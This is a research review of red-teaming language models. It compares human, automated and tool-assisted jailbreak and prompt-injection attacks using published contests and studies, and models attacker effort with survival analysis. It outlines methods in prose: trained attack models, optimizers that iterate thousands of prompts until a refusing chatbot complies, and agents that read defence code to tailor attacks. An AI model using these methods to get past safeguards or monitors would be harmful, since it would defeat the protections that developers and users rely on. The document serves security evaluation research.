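The search attack used a general-purpose language model that nobody had trained for attacking. OpenAI has since trained an automated red-teamer, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by playing against a group of defending models. Its training used about as much computing power as the final round of reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent flagship models.

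In each round, the training software picks a task for a defending model, a place where outside text could enter, and a harmful goal. GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender and read its responses before submitting a final attack. The software rejects attacks that break the rules, such as editing something a real outsider could not reach, and resumes the defender's task with any valid attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its work, and the software updates both. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

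To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the contest, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's shorter announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%.

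The gap is large, and the scenarios were new to GPT-Red. But the 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks rather than the share of scenarios that people could break between them. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average success rate, and in the original contest, contestants collectively beat every model on at least 35% of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues' rule, which credits people with any scenario that anyone broke, would give a higher figure, though it might still be well below 84%.

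The human attackers did not put in a fixed amount of effort either. GPT-5.1 was added to the contest partway through and received fewer attempts than any other model. Dziemian and colleagues also report that effort was uneven and that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. GPT-Red, by contrast, could test its drafts on the target, and it trained against past OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1. Neither account reports how many hours people spent.

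In the same test, ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack with no access to the target. Its success rose considerably when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Matching the human average on a first attempt reflects well on GPT-5.5, but it also suggests that the average doesn't represent what a strong person can achieve with time to experiment.

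GPT-Red's training seems to have helped most on difficult targets. In a test of ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to change a price, order an expensive item to sell for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Neither test included human attackers for comparison.

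Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of kinds of attack or whole situations that it would miss. It also had less training on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, both areas where Li and colleagues' red-teamers did well. On present evidence, a trained program now outperforms the average human attempt at prompt injection, but the contest scenarios could not show whether it beats expert jailbreakers.

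OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time against the new model in the contest scenarios. When the researchers reran attacks that people had written for the contest, none worked. But that test was static, like the one that showed 0% for GPT-5 Mini, and people who could study GPT-5.6 and adapt might do better. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

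### Whether people fall behind as models improve

There is also a general argument that human attackers will become less successful over time. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, suggest that success depends on the gap in ability between attacker and target. A person's ability stays roughly the same while models improve, so the target will eventually be more capable than the person attacking it.

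The researchers tested the idea in more than 600 pairings of an attacking AI model with a target model. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. The attackers then used four methods that imitate human persuasion on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries at each. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Success against a given target fell steeply once the target's score passed the attacker's.

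To express the gap, Panfilov and colleagues convert each exam score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtract the target's value from the attacker's. Calling the result δ, their median trend is

ln(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73δ − 0.79,

where s is the share of requests broken. An attacker exactly as able as its target has δ = 0 and breaks about 31% of requests. For a human attacker they assume an exam score of 89.8%. The formula then predicts that this person would break 64% of requests on a model that scores 80%, 11% on one that scores 95%, and 2% on one that scores 98%.

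The last two predictions show that the forecast is fragile. A three-point difference in the score on a multiple-choice exam cuts the expected success rate by about four-fifths, so a few flawed questions could change the forecast substantially. More importantly, no people took part. The forecast uses an assumed score to represent a human attacker, and the curve describes AI attackers using four fixed methods. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and apply a trick that works on one request to others, which their AI attackers did not do.

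A model's general ability is also an imperfect guide to how well it resists attacks. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how their developers trained them to refuse. In the contest that supplied OpenAI's scenarios, the correlation between a model's score on a hard science exam and people's success against it was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability. But the contest included only 13 models, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and within the Claude family the more capable models did resist better.

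GPT-Red shows a similar weakness on the attacking side. It started from the same model as ordinary GPT-5.5, but after special training it attacked far more successfully. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their approach might miss such a jump. If training can make a model better at attacking than its exam score would suggest, practice may do the same for a person, and an expert jailbreaker could stay effective against models that would outscore them on most exams.

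The argument is strongest for a person who works alone with a fixed set of tricks. But stronger AI models are also better attackers, and people can use them. One of Li and colleagues' red-teamers reported in 2024 that another chatbot had written some of the material for an attack, so their human results included some automated help.

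## What happens when people attack with tools

A person and a program can divide the work of an attack in ways that save the person hours of typing, make up for a skill they lack, or reduce the number of queries to the target. A single division of work rarely does all three, and a tool that saves hours often does so by sending far more queries.

### How people and tools share the work

Often a person supplies the strategy and a program tries variations of it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute who asked a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually complied. At one message a minute, sending 3,000 prompts by hand would take 50 hours. The algorithm saved most of that time but did not much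 reduce the skill needed, because people still had to choose the approach and build the algorithm. It also used far more queries than four people would have typed.

A program can instead find a weak spot and leave a person to turn it into an attack. It might show which words trigger a classifier, or offer a draft that almost works. This saves the time people would otherwise spend on ideas that fail. It can also save queries, if the person turns the draft into a working attack in fewer tries than the program would need.

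Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, watched 11 professional red-teamers use a tool that combines these approaches. Participants described a character, the tool rewrote harmful requests to fit it, and the participants edited the results. Those who made more edits had more successful attacks (r = 0.79), while those who created more characters had fewer (r = −0.68). Editing may therefore matter more than the number of characters, but 11 people are weak evidence. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people may keep editing when a draft seems close to working. Some participants valued the tool's suggestions mainly for prompting other ideas and didn't intend to follow them closely.

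A tool may also do only the scoring. Nasr and colleagues note that people who write every prompt themselves may still use an automated judge to evaluate the replies.

In another arrangement, a person directs an AI assistant that chooses the attacks or writes the code for them. This mainly reduces the skill the person needs. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe such a tool from their company, Dreadnode. The user states a goal in plain language, and an AI agent selects from more than 45 attacks, runs them and reports the results. They say the tool reduces weeks of work to hours, and that about 85% of its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model succeeded without any human-written code. But the case study had no control group, so it can't show how much time the agent saved.

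### Two early experiments with assisting tools

The two clearest measurements of how much effort a tool saves date from 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and neither involves jailbreaking. They are useful mainly for their methods of measuring effort.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a small classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets injured. Contractors then tried to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. Some had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most.

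The researchers strengthened the classifier by training it on successful attacks, including ones contractors wrote with the tool. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Strengthened | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

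The tool cut the time by about 35% against the original classifier and 41% against the strengthened one. The intervals are too wide to tell whether it helped more against the stronger defence.

The four figures also show how a robustness claim can go out of date. A tester who used only unassisted people would have reported that the new training more than doubled the time attackers needed, from 20 minutes to 44. But an attacker who had since acquired the tool would need 26 minutes, only 30% more than an unassisted attacker needed before the training.

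Contractors also tended to submit borderline failures, particularly against the stronger classifiers. When the researchers used the tool, they found more blatant failures, partly because they searched in different ways. Skill therefore still gave attackers an advantage when they had the tool. The failures that took attackers 26 minutes to find against the strengthened classifier were also probably less serious than those that took 13 minutes before it was strengthened.

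In a larger experiment, Ziegler and colleagues gave every contractor the tool and compared four versions of the classifier. Each day they randomly assigned each contractor a version without revealing which. Random assignment kept the best contractors from clustering on one version. They do not describe random assignment for the smaller comparison of work with and without the tool, so differences between contractors could explain part of the gap.

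The task also differed from jailbreaking in ways that probably made the tool more useful. The tool relied on the classifier's internal workings and showed the exact score after every edit, whereas a chatbot's users normally see only its replies. An attack needed just one wrong classification, while a jailbreak has to get a long, accurate answer out of a model.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, did assign people at random. Crowdworkers read short passages from Wikipedia and wrote questions about them, earning a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. In eighteen of the task's twenty versions, an assistant suggested questions that the worker could accept, edit or ignore. Other workers checked that the questions were valid. The table shows five of the versions in which workers tried to fool the model.

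| Help from the assistant | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Median time per fooling question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 4,863 seconds |
| Suggestions, after training on ordinary questions | 61.1 seconds | 2.25% | 3,501 seconds |
| The same, but starting with suggestions the model had answered worst | 62.6 seconds | 4.66% | 1,750 seconds |
| The same ordering, after training on questions people had written to fool models | 63.9 seconds | 6.30% | 1,262 seconds |
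| The same, with a suggested answer as well | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 668 seconds |

With the most help, the time per success fell from 81 minutes to 11. Ordinary suggestions accounted for little of this drop. Sorting the suggestions by how badly the model had answered them cut the time in half, but software had to query the model beforehand, so queries replaced some of the human time. Training the assistant on questions from earlier attackers passed their discoveries on to the new workers, and the times in the table don't include the effort the earlier attackers spent making them.

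The fourth row shows why testers should measure effort per success. Workers with that assistant spent slightly longer on each question than workers with no help, but needed about three-quarters less time per success. Another assistant slowed workers to 72.1 seconds per question but still cut their time per success by more than 60%.

However, finding a question that a model answers wrongly is much easier than getting past safeguards. Even without help, about one question in 54 fooled the model, so software could easily collect promising examples to offer the workers. Against a well-defended chatbot, a program may find few or no near misses to pass on.

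### The Crucible puzzles

The largest comparison of manual, automated and mixed attacks on language models comes from Crucible, a site where Dreadnode invites the public to attack AI systems in security puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the user wins by getting the system to reveal a secret string. Users can type into a chat window or send attempts from a program. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made at 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025.

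They counted how often a user eventually solved a puzzle, treating each user's work on each puzzle as one case.

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Mixed | 187 | 63.1% |

Users chose their own methods, and many may have turned to a program only after failing by hand, so the results don't establish that people made their programs less effective.

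Suppose that half of all users can solve a puzzle by hand. A program would solve it for 95% of those users and for 60% of the others, who are less skilled and write weaker programs. If everyone starts with a program, 77.5% solve the puzzle. If everyone starts by hand and writes a program only after failing, 80% solve it. But the users who succeed by hand never write a program, so they count as manual. Only the other half count as mixed, and 60% of them solve it. The mixed cases would therefore have a much lower solve rate than the automated ones, even though trying both methods is slightly better than relying on a program.

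The labels are also uncertain, because Mulla and colleagues had to infer who used a program. They divided each user's work on a puzzle into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than five minutes. They initially labeled sessions with over 1,000 requests, or over 40 within a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual. They then used a statistical classifier and two language models to help label the rest. The language models disagreed, with one labeling 580 sessions as automated and the other 881. A case counted as mixed if the user had sessions of both kinds.

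Under these rules, a purely automated effort could count as mixed by accident. Someone might stop their program, spend ten minutes fixing it and test the new version with five requests, which would look like a manual session. Longer efforts have more chances to collect both labels, and they also fail more often. Users spent a median of 42 minutes on puzzles they failed to solve and 22 minutes on those they solved. The ten-request rule also puts most people who gave up quickly into the manual group, which lowers that group's solve rate.

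The puzzles varied widely in difficulty. Users working by hand solved 95% of cases on the two easiest and none on two others, where an unusually large share of users (48% and 85%) tried automation. The overall rates for each method therefore come from different mixtures of puzzles.

Comparing users within each puzzle avoids that problem. On 25 of the 30 puzzles, users who automated at least part of their work had a higher solve rate than those who worked only by hand, so differences between puzzles are unlikely to explain all of automation's advantage. But the users who automated may have been more skilled or more determined, and many puzzles had only a handful of them. The per-puzzle results also combine mixed and fully automated cases, so they can't show whether mixing manual and automated work helped.

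The median successful manual effort took 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. But the automated times come mostly from harder puzzles because, as Mulla and colleagues point out, hardly anyone would write a program for a puzzle they could solve by hand in a few minutes.

These times don't measure working hours either, because the clock runs from a user's first submission to the solution and includes every break. On one puzzle, the two automated solutions took an average of about 1,818 hours, or nearly 11 weeks. The clock also leaves out any time a user spent writing a program before the first submission. The paper reports that automation was twice as fast as manual work on one puzzle, but its results table lists no manual solutions for that puzzle.

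Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. A few very active users can distort such averages, and one person made 37,698 attempts. Crucible invites attacks, so extra attempts carried little risk there, but on a commercial service they could get an attacker's account closed.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people choose promising lines of attack and use programs to explore variations of them. This advice is sensible and consistent with the Crucible data, but the data cannot confirm it because the mixed cases include many kinds of collaboration and probably some that involved no collaboration.

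### AI assistants that write the attack

Language models can now write programs that once required a person who could code. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) is an early account of using one to write an attack. AI-Guardian was a defence meant to stop people from fooling an image classifier with slightly altered pictures. Carlini explained each step of the attack in plain language, and GPT-4 wrote the code, apart from small corrections. The attack reduced the defence's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%.

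Carlini had no doubt that writing the attack by hand would have been faster than using GPT-4. The attack also relied on Carlini's judgement, both to recognize from the published evaluation that the defence was probably weak and to supply the ideas for the attack. Some of those ideas were bad, and GPT-4 turned them into working code anyway. A beginner with the same assistant would have had trouble telling whether an attack failed because the idea was bad or because the code was faulty.

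Later researchers asked AI agents to do more of the thinking. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the paper and code for image-classifier defences and asked them to break each one. The agent that did best on simplified, exercise-style defences broke 75% of them, but only 13% of defences in their original research code. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in research code. Giving agents a paper that explained how to break a defence made no significant difference, which suggests that they struggled to turn an idea into a working attack on messy code. Coding agents have improved so much since these early 2025 results that the low figures are a poor guide to current agents.

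By late 2025, coding assistants could work out how defences for language models operated and write attacks to suit them. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025), researchers gave assistants such as Claude Code the source code of three defences against prompt injection. The assistants identified each defence's hidden prompts and assumptions, and their tailored attacks raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

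One of the three defences was MELON, which Nasr and colleagues' search had beaten more often when it had information about how the defence worked. An assistant that can read the code could explain the defence to someone who can't. This lowers the skill needed for an adaptive attack, so testers should no longer assume that only specialists will tailor an attack to a published defence.

*Claudini* (2026) goes further by having agents invent the attack methods. The researchers gave each agent 33 existing methods, their results and a way to test new ones, then let it repeatedly propose, write and test improvements. One target was an OpenAI open-weight model that screens messages for harmful content. The researchers tested attacks on this model with 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen during development. The best new method succeeded on 80% of them, compared with 48% for the best existing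 method. A second, independent run reached 75%.

However, the agents did much worse when they started with only one existing method. They progressed mostly by recombining and tuning methods that people had already published, and new ideas were rare. In that sense, these attacks still combined human and automated work, but people had done their part years earlier, and an attacker's own hours would not include it.

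Automated attacks may not always need a library of known jailbreaks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents an automated method that beat commercial classifiers without using any, although people designed the method.

Coding assistants therefore replace some skills much better than others. They can supply programming ability and knowledge of published attacks, which were the main obstacles for a beginner. They are less useful against a company that keeps its defences secret, since the assistants in *Locks Tested Without Burglars* and the agents in *Claudini* could examine what they were attacking. The attacker also still needs subject knowledge to judge the answers. An assistant's own safeguards may get in the way, leaving the attacker with two models to jailbreak.

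### The lack of a randomized jailbreak trial

To measure how much a tool helps people jailbreak a current model, researchers would need to randomly assign people to work with or without the tool. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The study by Deng and colleagues is the closest in subject matter. But all 11 participants worked by hand for about ten minutes, then with a simpler tool for ten, then with the full tool for thirty. Any improvement could be due to practice or the extra time, and tiredness could have hidden some of the tool's benefit. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a larger, controlled experiment.

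The study with the closest design is a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a research organization. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to leading AI models and asked everyone to complete hacking challenges. The trial measured how much AI helps people hack computer systems. It provides no direct evidence about jailbreaking, because the participants did not attack the AI models.

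Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant either. AI helped novices most at the start of a challenge, perhaps by teaching them the basics or encouraging them to keep going. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges with or without AI, so those results could not show whether AI helped. A jailbreak trial would have the same problem if nobody could jailbreak the target model.

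Safeguards also slowed some participants down. Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A tool that refused less often might have helped more.

A jailbreak trial would need to be much larger. Suppose a tool raised the share of people who can jailbreak a particular model from 50% to 65%. If each person attacked one model, researchers would need about 170 people in each group, more than twice as many as RAND recruited in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each person attack several models would lower that number, but Deng and colleagues found it extremely difficult to recruit experienced red-teamers even for a study of 11.

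## A model of the effort a combined attack takes

Until somebody runs such a trial, a mathematical model can show how a person's ideas and a program's speed might combine, and which measurements would test this. Most of the mathematics comes from reliability engineering, the study of how long machines run before they fail.

### Effort in place of time

Time is a poor measure of security, because a computer with weak defences can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, therefore proposed measuring the effort an attacker puts in before the first breach. They defined effort to include money, experience and practice on other systems, which the target's running time does not measure.

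A survival curve gives the chance that a system is still unbroken after a given amount of effort. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of effort that the system breaks, given that it hasn't broken yet. If the hazard is a constant λ, the chance of surviving effort x is e^(−λx), and the average effort to a break is 1/λ. For example, a hazard of 0.02 per hour means an average of 50 hours. Because the hazard is constant, someone who has worked for 30 hours without success should still expect to need another 50.

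Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that the hazard of a real attack stays constant. It falls if attackers try their best ideas first and have only worse ones left, and it rises if they learn from their failures. It also rises when an attacker guesses passwords without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 0.1% chance of success, but after 900 failures the next one has a 1% chance. The falling and rising effects might roughly cancel out. An attacker might also never break some systems, in which case the survival curve would level off above zero and the average effort would be infinite.

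To settle such questions, they called for experiments in which "tame" attackers would try to break into a real system. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes undergraduates attacking a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded the students' actions.

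*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses experiments of this kind to divide an attack into three phases. Breaches are rare while attackers are still learning, much more frequent while they work through standard attacks, and rare again once they have to invent new ones. The times between breaches in the standard phase fitted a constant hazard.

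That favours a simple model, but the phase may be the wrong one for a well-defended AI model, where testers soon have to invent their own techniques. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed real intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years and questioned the constant-hazard assumption. However, those data record calendar time, and the effort behind the attacks may have varied from week to week.

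### Attackers who stop before they succeed

Many attackers give up, and an estimate of effort should include the hours they spent. Statisticians call a record censored if it ends before the event they are studying, which here is a successful attack. Suppose ten people attack a model. One succeeds after 5 hours and another after 20. Four people give up after 10 hours, and the last four stop after 40. If the hazard is constant, the standard estimate of the average effort is the group's total of 225 hours divided by its two successes, or 112.5 hours. Averaging only the two successful attacks would give 12.5 hours, which is far too low because it leaves out the time spent by the eight people who gave up.

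If the hazard might change, testers can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. At each success, the method multiplies the curve by the share of people still working who did not succeed at that point. After the first success, the curve is at 0.9. Only five people are still working at the second success, so the curve drops to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The estimated chance of a break within 20 hours is 28%, compared with the 20% found by dividing two successes by ten people.

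Both calculations assume that the people who quit had the same prospects as those who carried on, which often looks doubtful. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest in which teams attacked AI systems protected by various defences. Of the 170 teams that opened the hardest challenge, 96 never solved it. Of the 124 teams that solved at least ten of the 11 challenges, 73 solved this one, compared with only one of the other 46. If the weaker teams also quit sooner, the Kaplan–Meier method would make the challenge look easier than it was for a typical team.

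*TRACE* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several turns of conversation, calculates the effort per success by dividing the average effort per request by the share of requests broken. This equals the total effort, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. Using this measure can noticeably change how strong a defence looks. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers tried to make versions of GPT-5 Mini violate instructions that should have taken priority over theirs. The last column of the table applies the *TRACE* formula to the results.

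| Target | Attempts per task | Tasks broken | Attempts per broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 91 |
| After training to resist such attacks | 52.4 | 11.7% | 448 |
| After training, with a monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 607 |

The training made the model about three times as hard to break when measured by the share of tasks broken, and about five times as hard when measured by attempts, because people also tried more often on each task. These multiples are approximate. *IH-Challenge* reports higher success rates per attempt than the last column implies, perhaps because some people kept submitting after they had succeeded.

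The researchers also offered bounties to encourage people to keep trying. Each combination of model and task type had one bounty, usually $510, split among everyone who succeeded. Fewer people succeeded on the hard combinations, so each success there paid more.

### Counting the strategies an attack needs

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied survival analysis to automated jailbreaks. They attacked AI agents that can use tools and measured effort by the number of strategies tried. One language model plans a multi-step strategy for a harmful task, and another carries it out in conversation with the agent. Two judges check each reply, one for refusals and one for whether the step is complete. The attack succeeds when the agent completes every step. The researchers allowed up to ten strategies, each with at most ten turns, on 176 prompts built from 44 harmful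 tasks.

They plot a discovery curve, which shows the share of prompts that the attack has broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. It equals one minus the survival curve. The Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery is the sum of the curve's ten heights. Suppose an attack has broken half of the prompts on each of two agents after ten strategies, so their success rates are identical. If every success comes with the first strategy on one agent and with the tenth on the other, the first agent scores 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the second scores 0.5.

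Talokar and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier method to draw these curves, but it makes little difference in their test. They tried all ten strategies on every prompt unless one succeeded earlier, so counting the successes gives the same result. The method would be more useful for data on human attackers, who can stop at any point.

Their hazard ratios could be more useful still. A hazard ratio compares the chance that the next strategy succeeds under two conditions, given that none has succeeded so far. They compared attacks in different languages on the same harmful tasks. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Urdu to English was 1.18 to 2.08, so Urdu made jailbreaks easier. Against Qwen3-Next, the interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74. In many of the failed attacks, the agent tried to help but used its tools badly and never finished the task, so the lower ratio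 doesn't necessarily mean better safeguards.

The same calculation could compare people working with and without an optimizer. A ratio of five would mean that, among people who had not yet succeeded, those with the optimizer were five times as likely to succeed in the next hour.

However, the discovery score treats a one-turn strategy and a ten-turn strategy as equal effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts queries and gives a success less credit the more extra queries it took. It scores every failure as zero, however much effort the attacker spent, so a defence that survives 10 queries per request gets the same score as one that survives 1,000. Both scores can rank attacks that had the same budget, but neither gives the expected effort of a jailbreak.

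Talokar and colleagues also tested which part of their system mattered most by replacing its language models with weaker ones. With weaker judges and a weaker model conducting the conversation, the agents' score for completing harmful tasks stayed within three percentage points of the original. When the researchers also weakened the model that planned the strategies, the score fell from 69.7% to 58.8%. This suggests that good strategies were scarcer than the ability to carry them out, though the researchers tested only one target this way.

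### Ideas multiplied by execution

A simple illustrative model can separate the two. Its numbers are invented, and it does not describe any real system or come from a published study.

A person produces r promising ideas per hour, and each idea has a chance s of becoming a working jailbreak. The hazard is then r × s per hour. Suppose an expert has one promising idea every two hours, so r is 0.5. Working by hand, the expert turns 4% of ideas into jailbreaks. An optimizer that tries 2,000 variations of each idea raises s to 20%, but it does not generate promising ideas itself.

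| | Expert by hand | Expert with optimizer | Optimizer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per hour (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance per idea (s) | 4% | 20% | – |
| Hazard per hour | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average time to a jailbreak | 50 hours | 10 hours | never |
| Chance of no break in 40 hours | 45% | 2% | 100% |
| Expected cost | $7,500 | about $1,600 | – |

The costs are based on an assumed wage of $150 an hour for the expert and an assumed price of one cent for each of the optimizer's queries. Working by hand for 50 hours costs $7,500. Working with the optimizer for 10 hours costs $1,500, plus $100 for queries, because the expert has an average of five ideas in that time and the optimizer makes 2,000 queries for each idea.

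Suppose the developer tests this model twice, once with the optimizer alone and once with an expert who works by hand for 40 hours. The optimizer finds no jailbreak, and there is a 45% chance that the expert finds none either. The developer could then report two clean results for a model that an expert with an optimizer has a 98% chance of breaking in the same 40 hours. Running more automated queries would not help, because the optimizer has no ideas to work on. Doubling the expert's hours would still leave a 20% chance that the expert finds nothing.

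Results from Timm and colleagues suggest that human judgement can change the chance per idea by this much or more. For Grok 4.5, 63 of their 1,000 random candidates (6.3%) became universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 that a red-teamer specified (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. The red-teamer's choices multiplied the success rate by about 12 for Grok 4.5 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

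Neither set of candidates produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying a chance of success that is zero, or very close to it, achieves little. The red-teamer's candidates also did best against the same models and in the same domains as the random ones, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited known weaknesses more effectively without finding new ones. But Timm and colleagues tested only one red-teamer and used no adaptive attacks, so their results can't show what an optimizer would have added.

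The least realistic assumption is that the optimizer produces no ideas. Recent systems generate their own strategies, as *Helpful to a Fault* and OpenAI's GPT-Red both show. A program that produced 20 weak ideas an hour, each with a 0.5% chance of success, would take 10 hours per jailbreak, the same as the expert working with the optimizer. At $20 of queries per idea, it would cost about $4,000 and need no expert. In this example, combining a person with the program still saves money, but the saving would disappear if the program's ideas became two and a half times as likely to succeed.

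### Learning, fatigue and differences in skill

Suppose experts working by hand learn steadily, so that their hazard is twice its starting level after 20 hours and three times that level after 40. The chance of no break in 40 hours then falls from 45% to 20%. If they instead run out of good ideas and their hazard halves every 20 hours, that chance rises from 45% to 65%, and 56% of attacks never succeed. With the optimizer, 6% would never succeed.

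People may also need to learn how to use a tool. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that the higher-scoring teams in a hacking contest tended to hand an AI assistant whole challenges at first, then increasingly broke them into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams and less experienced users shifted towards handing over whole challenges. A short test could therefore underestimate what a person and an optimizer can eventually do together, and it may favour people who already know the tool.

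Hard thinking is also tiring. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people each spent 45 minutes trying to elicit harmful behaviour from a language model. They made about 5.5 attempts an hour and, on average, rated effort highest of six kinds of workload. One person asked to stop ten minutes early. Multiplying that hourly pace by 40 would probably overestimate how many ideas people have in a working week.

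The hazard can fall for reasons other than fatigue. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, 158 of 217 teams (73%) solved a challenge within an hour of opening their first one. Fifteen of the remaining 59 (25%) did so in the second hour. Between the sixth hour and the twenty-fourth, about 4% of the remaining teams succeeded each hour. Much of this decline could come from differences between teams, since the quickest teams succeed early and the slower ones remain. The times also include hours when people slept, and the 217 include only teams that eventually solved a challenge.

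Differences in skill strongly affect the two-stage model's results. Suppose half of all experts have twice the average chance of success per idea and the other half have none. The average is unchanged, but the chance that a randomly chosen expert with an optimizer finds nothing in 40 hours rises from 2% to 50%. A developer that hires only one expert might therefore find no break just because it chose the wrong person. Hiring four people for ten hours each would cost the same and reduce the chance of finding nothing to about 10%.

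### Attackers who share ideas

With a constant hazard and independent attackers, only the total effort matters, so five people working 8 hours each have the same chance of success as one person working 40. Littlewood and colleagues considered this assumption naive, because different attackers may draw on the same small stock of standard ideas. If half of the five people's 20 ideas are duplicates, their chance of finding nothing by hand rises from 45% to about 67%.

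Sharing notes prevents such repetition and lets everyone build on attacks that almost worked. Littlewood and colleagues also suggested that attackers might do better than they would independently by deliberately dividing different approaches among themselves. *IH-Challenge* used a shared bounty that discouraged people from helping one another, because the researchers wanted to measure individual ability, so its results may underestimate what a coordinated group could do.

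Duplicates also complicate Timm and colleagues' estimates of search effort. Ten minor variations of one jailbreak technique represent one weakness rather than ten. Their method measures how many ingredients the successful candidates share and raises the estimated effort when they overlap a lot. A tester counting promising ideas needs a similar rule so that a red-teamer who rewords one idea 20 times isn't credited with 20 ideas.

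### Query limits, supervision and patches

Account bans can reverse an optimizer's advantage over a human expert. Suppose an attacker can make only 4,000 queries before a permanent ban. An optimizer that needs 2,000 queries per idea can try two ideas, which gives it a 36% chance of success. An expert who spends 40 queries per idea can try 100 ideas by hand, which gives a 98% chance but takes about 200 hours.

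Supervising the optimizer also takes time. If preparing each search and reading its results takes an hour, each idea takes the expert three hours, and finding a jailbreak takes 15 hours on average. The optimizer still saves the expert time unless supervising it adds more than eight hours per idea. Building the optimizer takes time too, but the expert can reuse it in later attacks.

The model also treats the searches as instantaneous. At ten seconds a query, 2,000 consecutive queries take about five and a half hours, so the optimizer would fall behind an expert who has a new idea every two hours. The attacker could run several searches at once, but that might be easier for the developer's monitors to spot.

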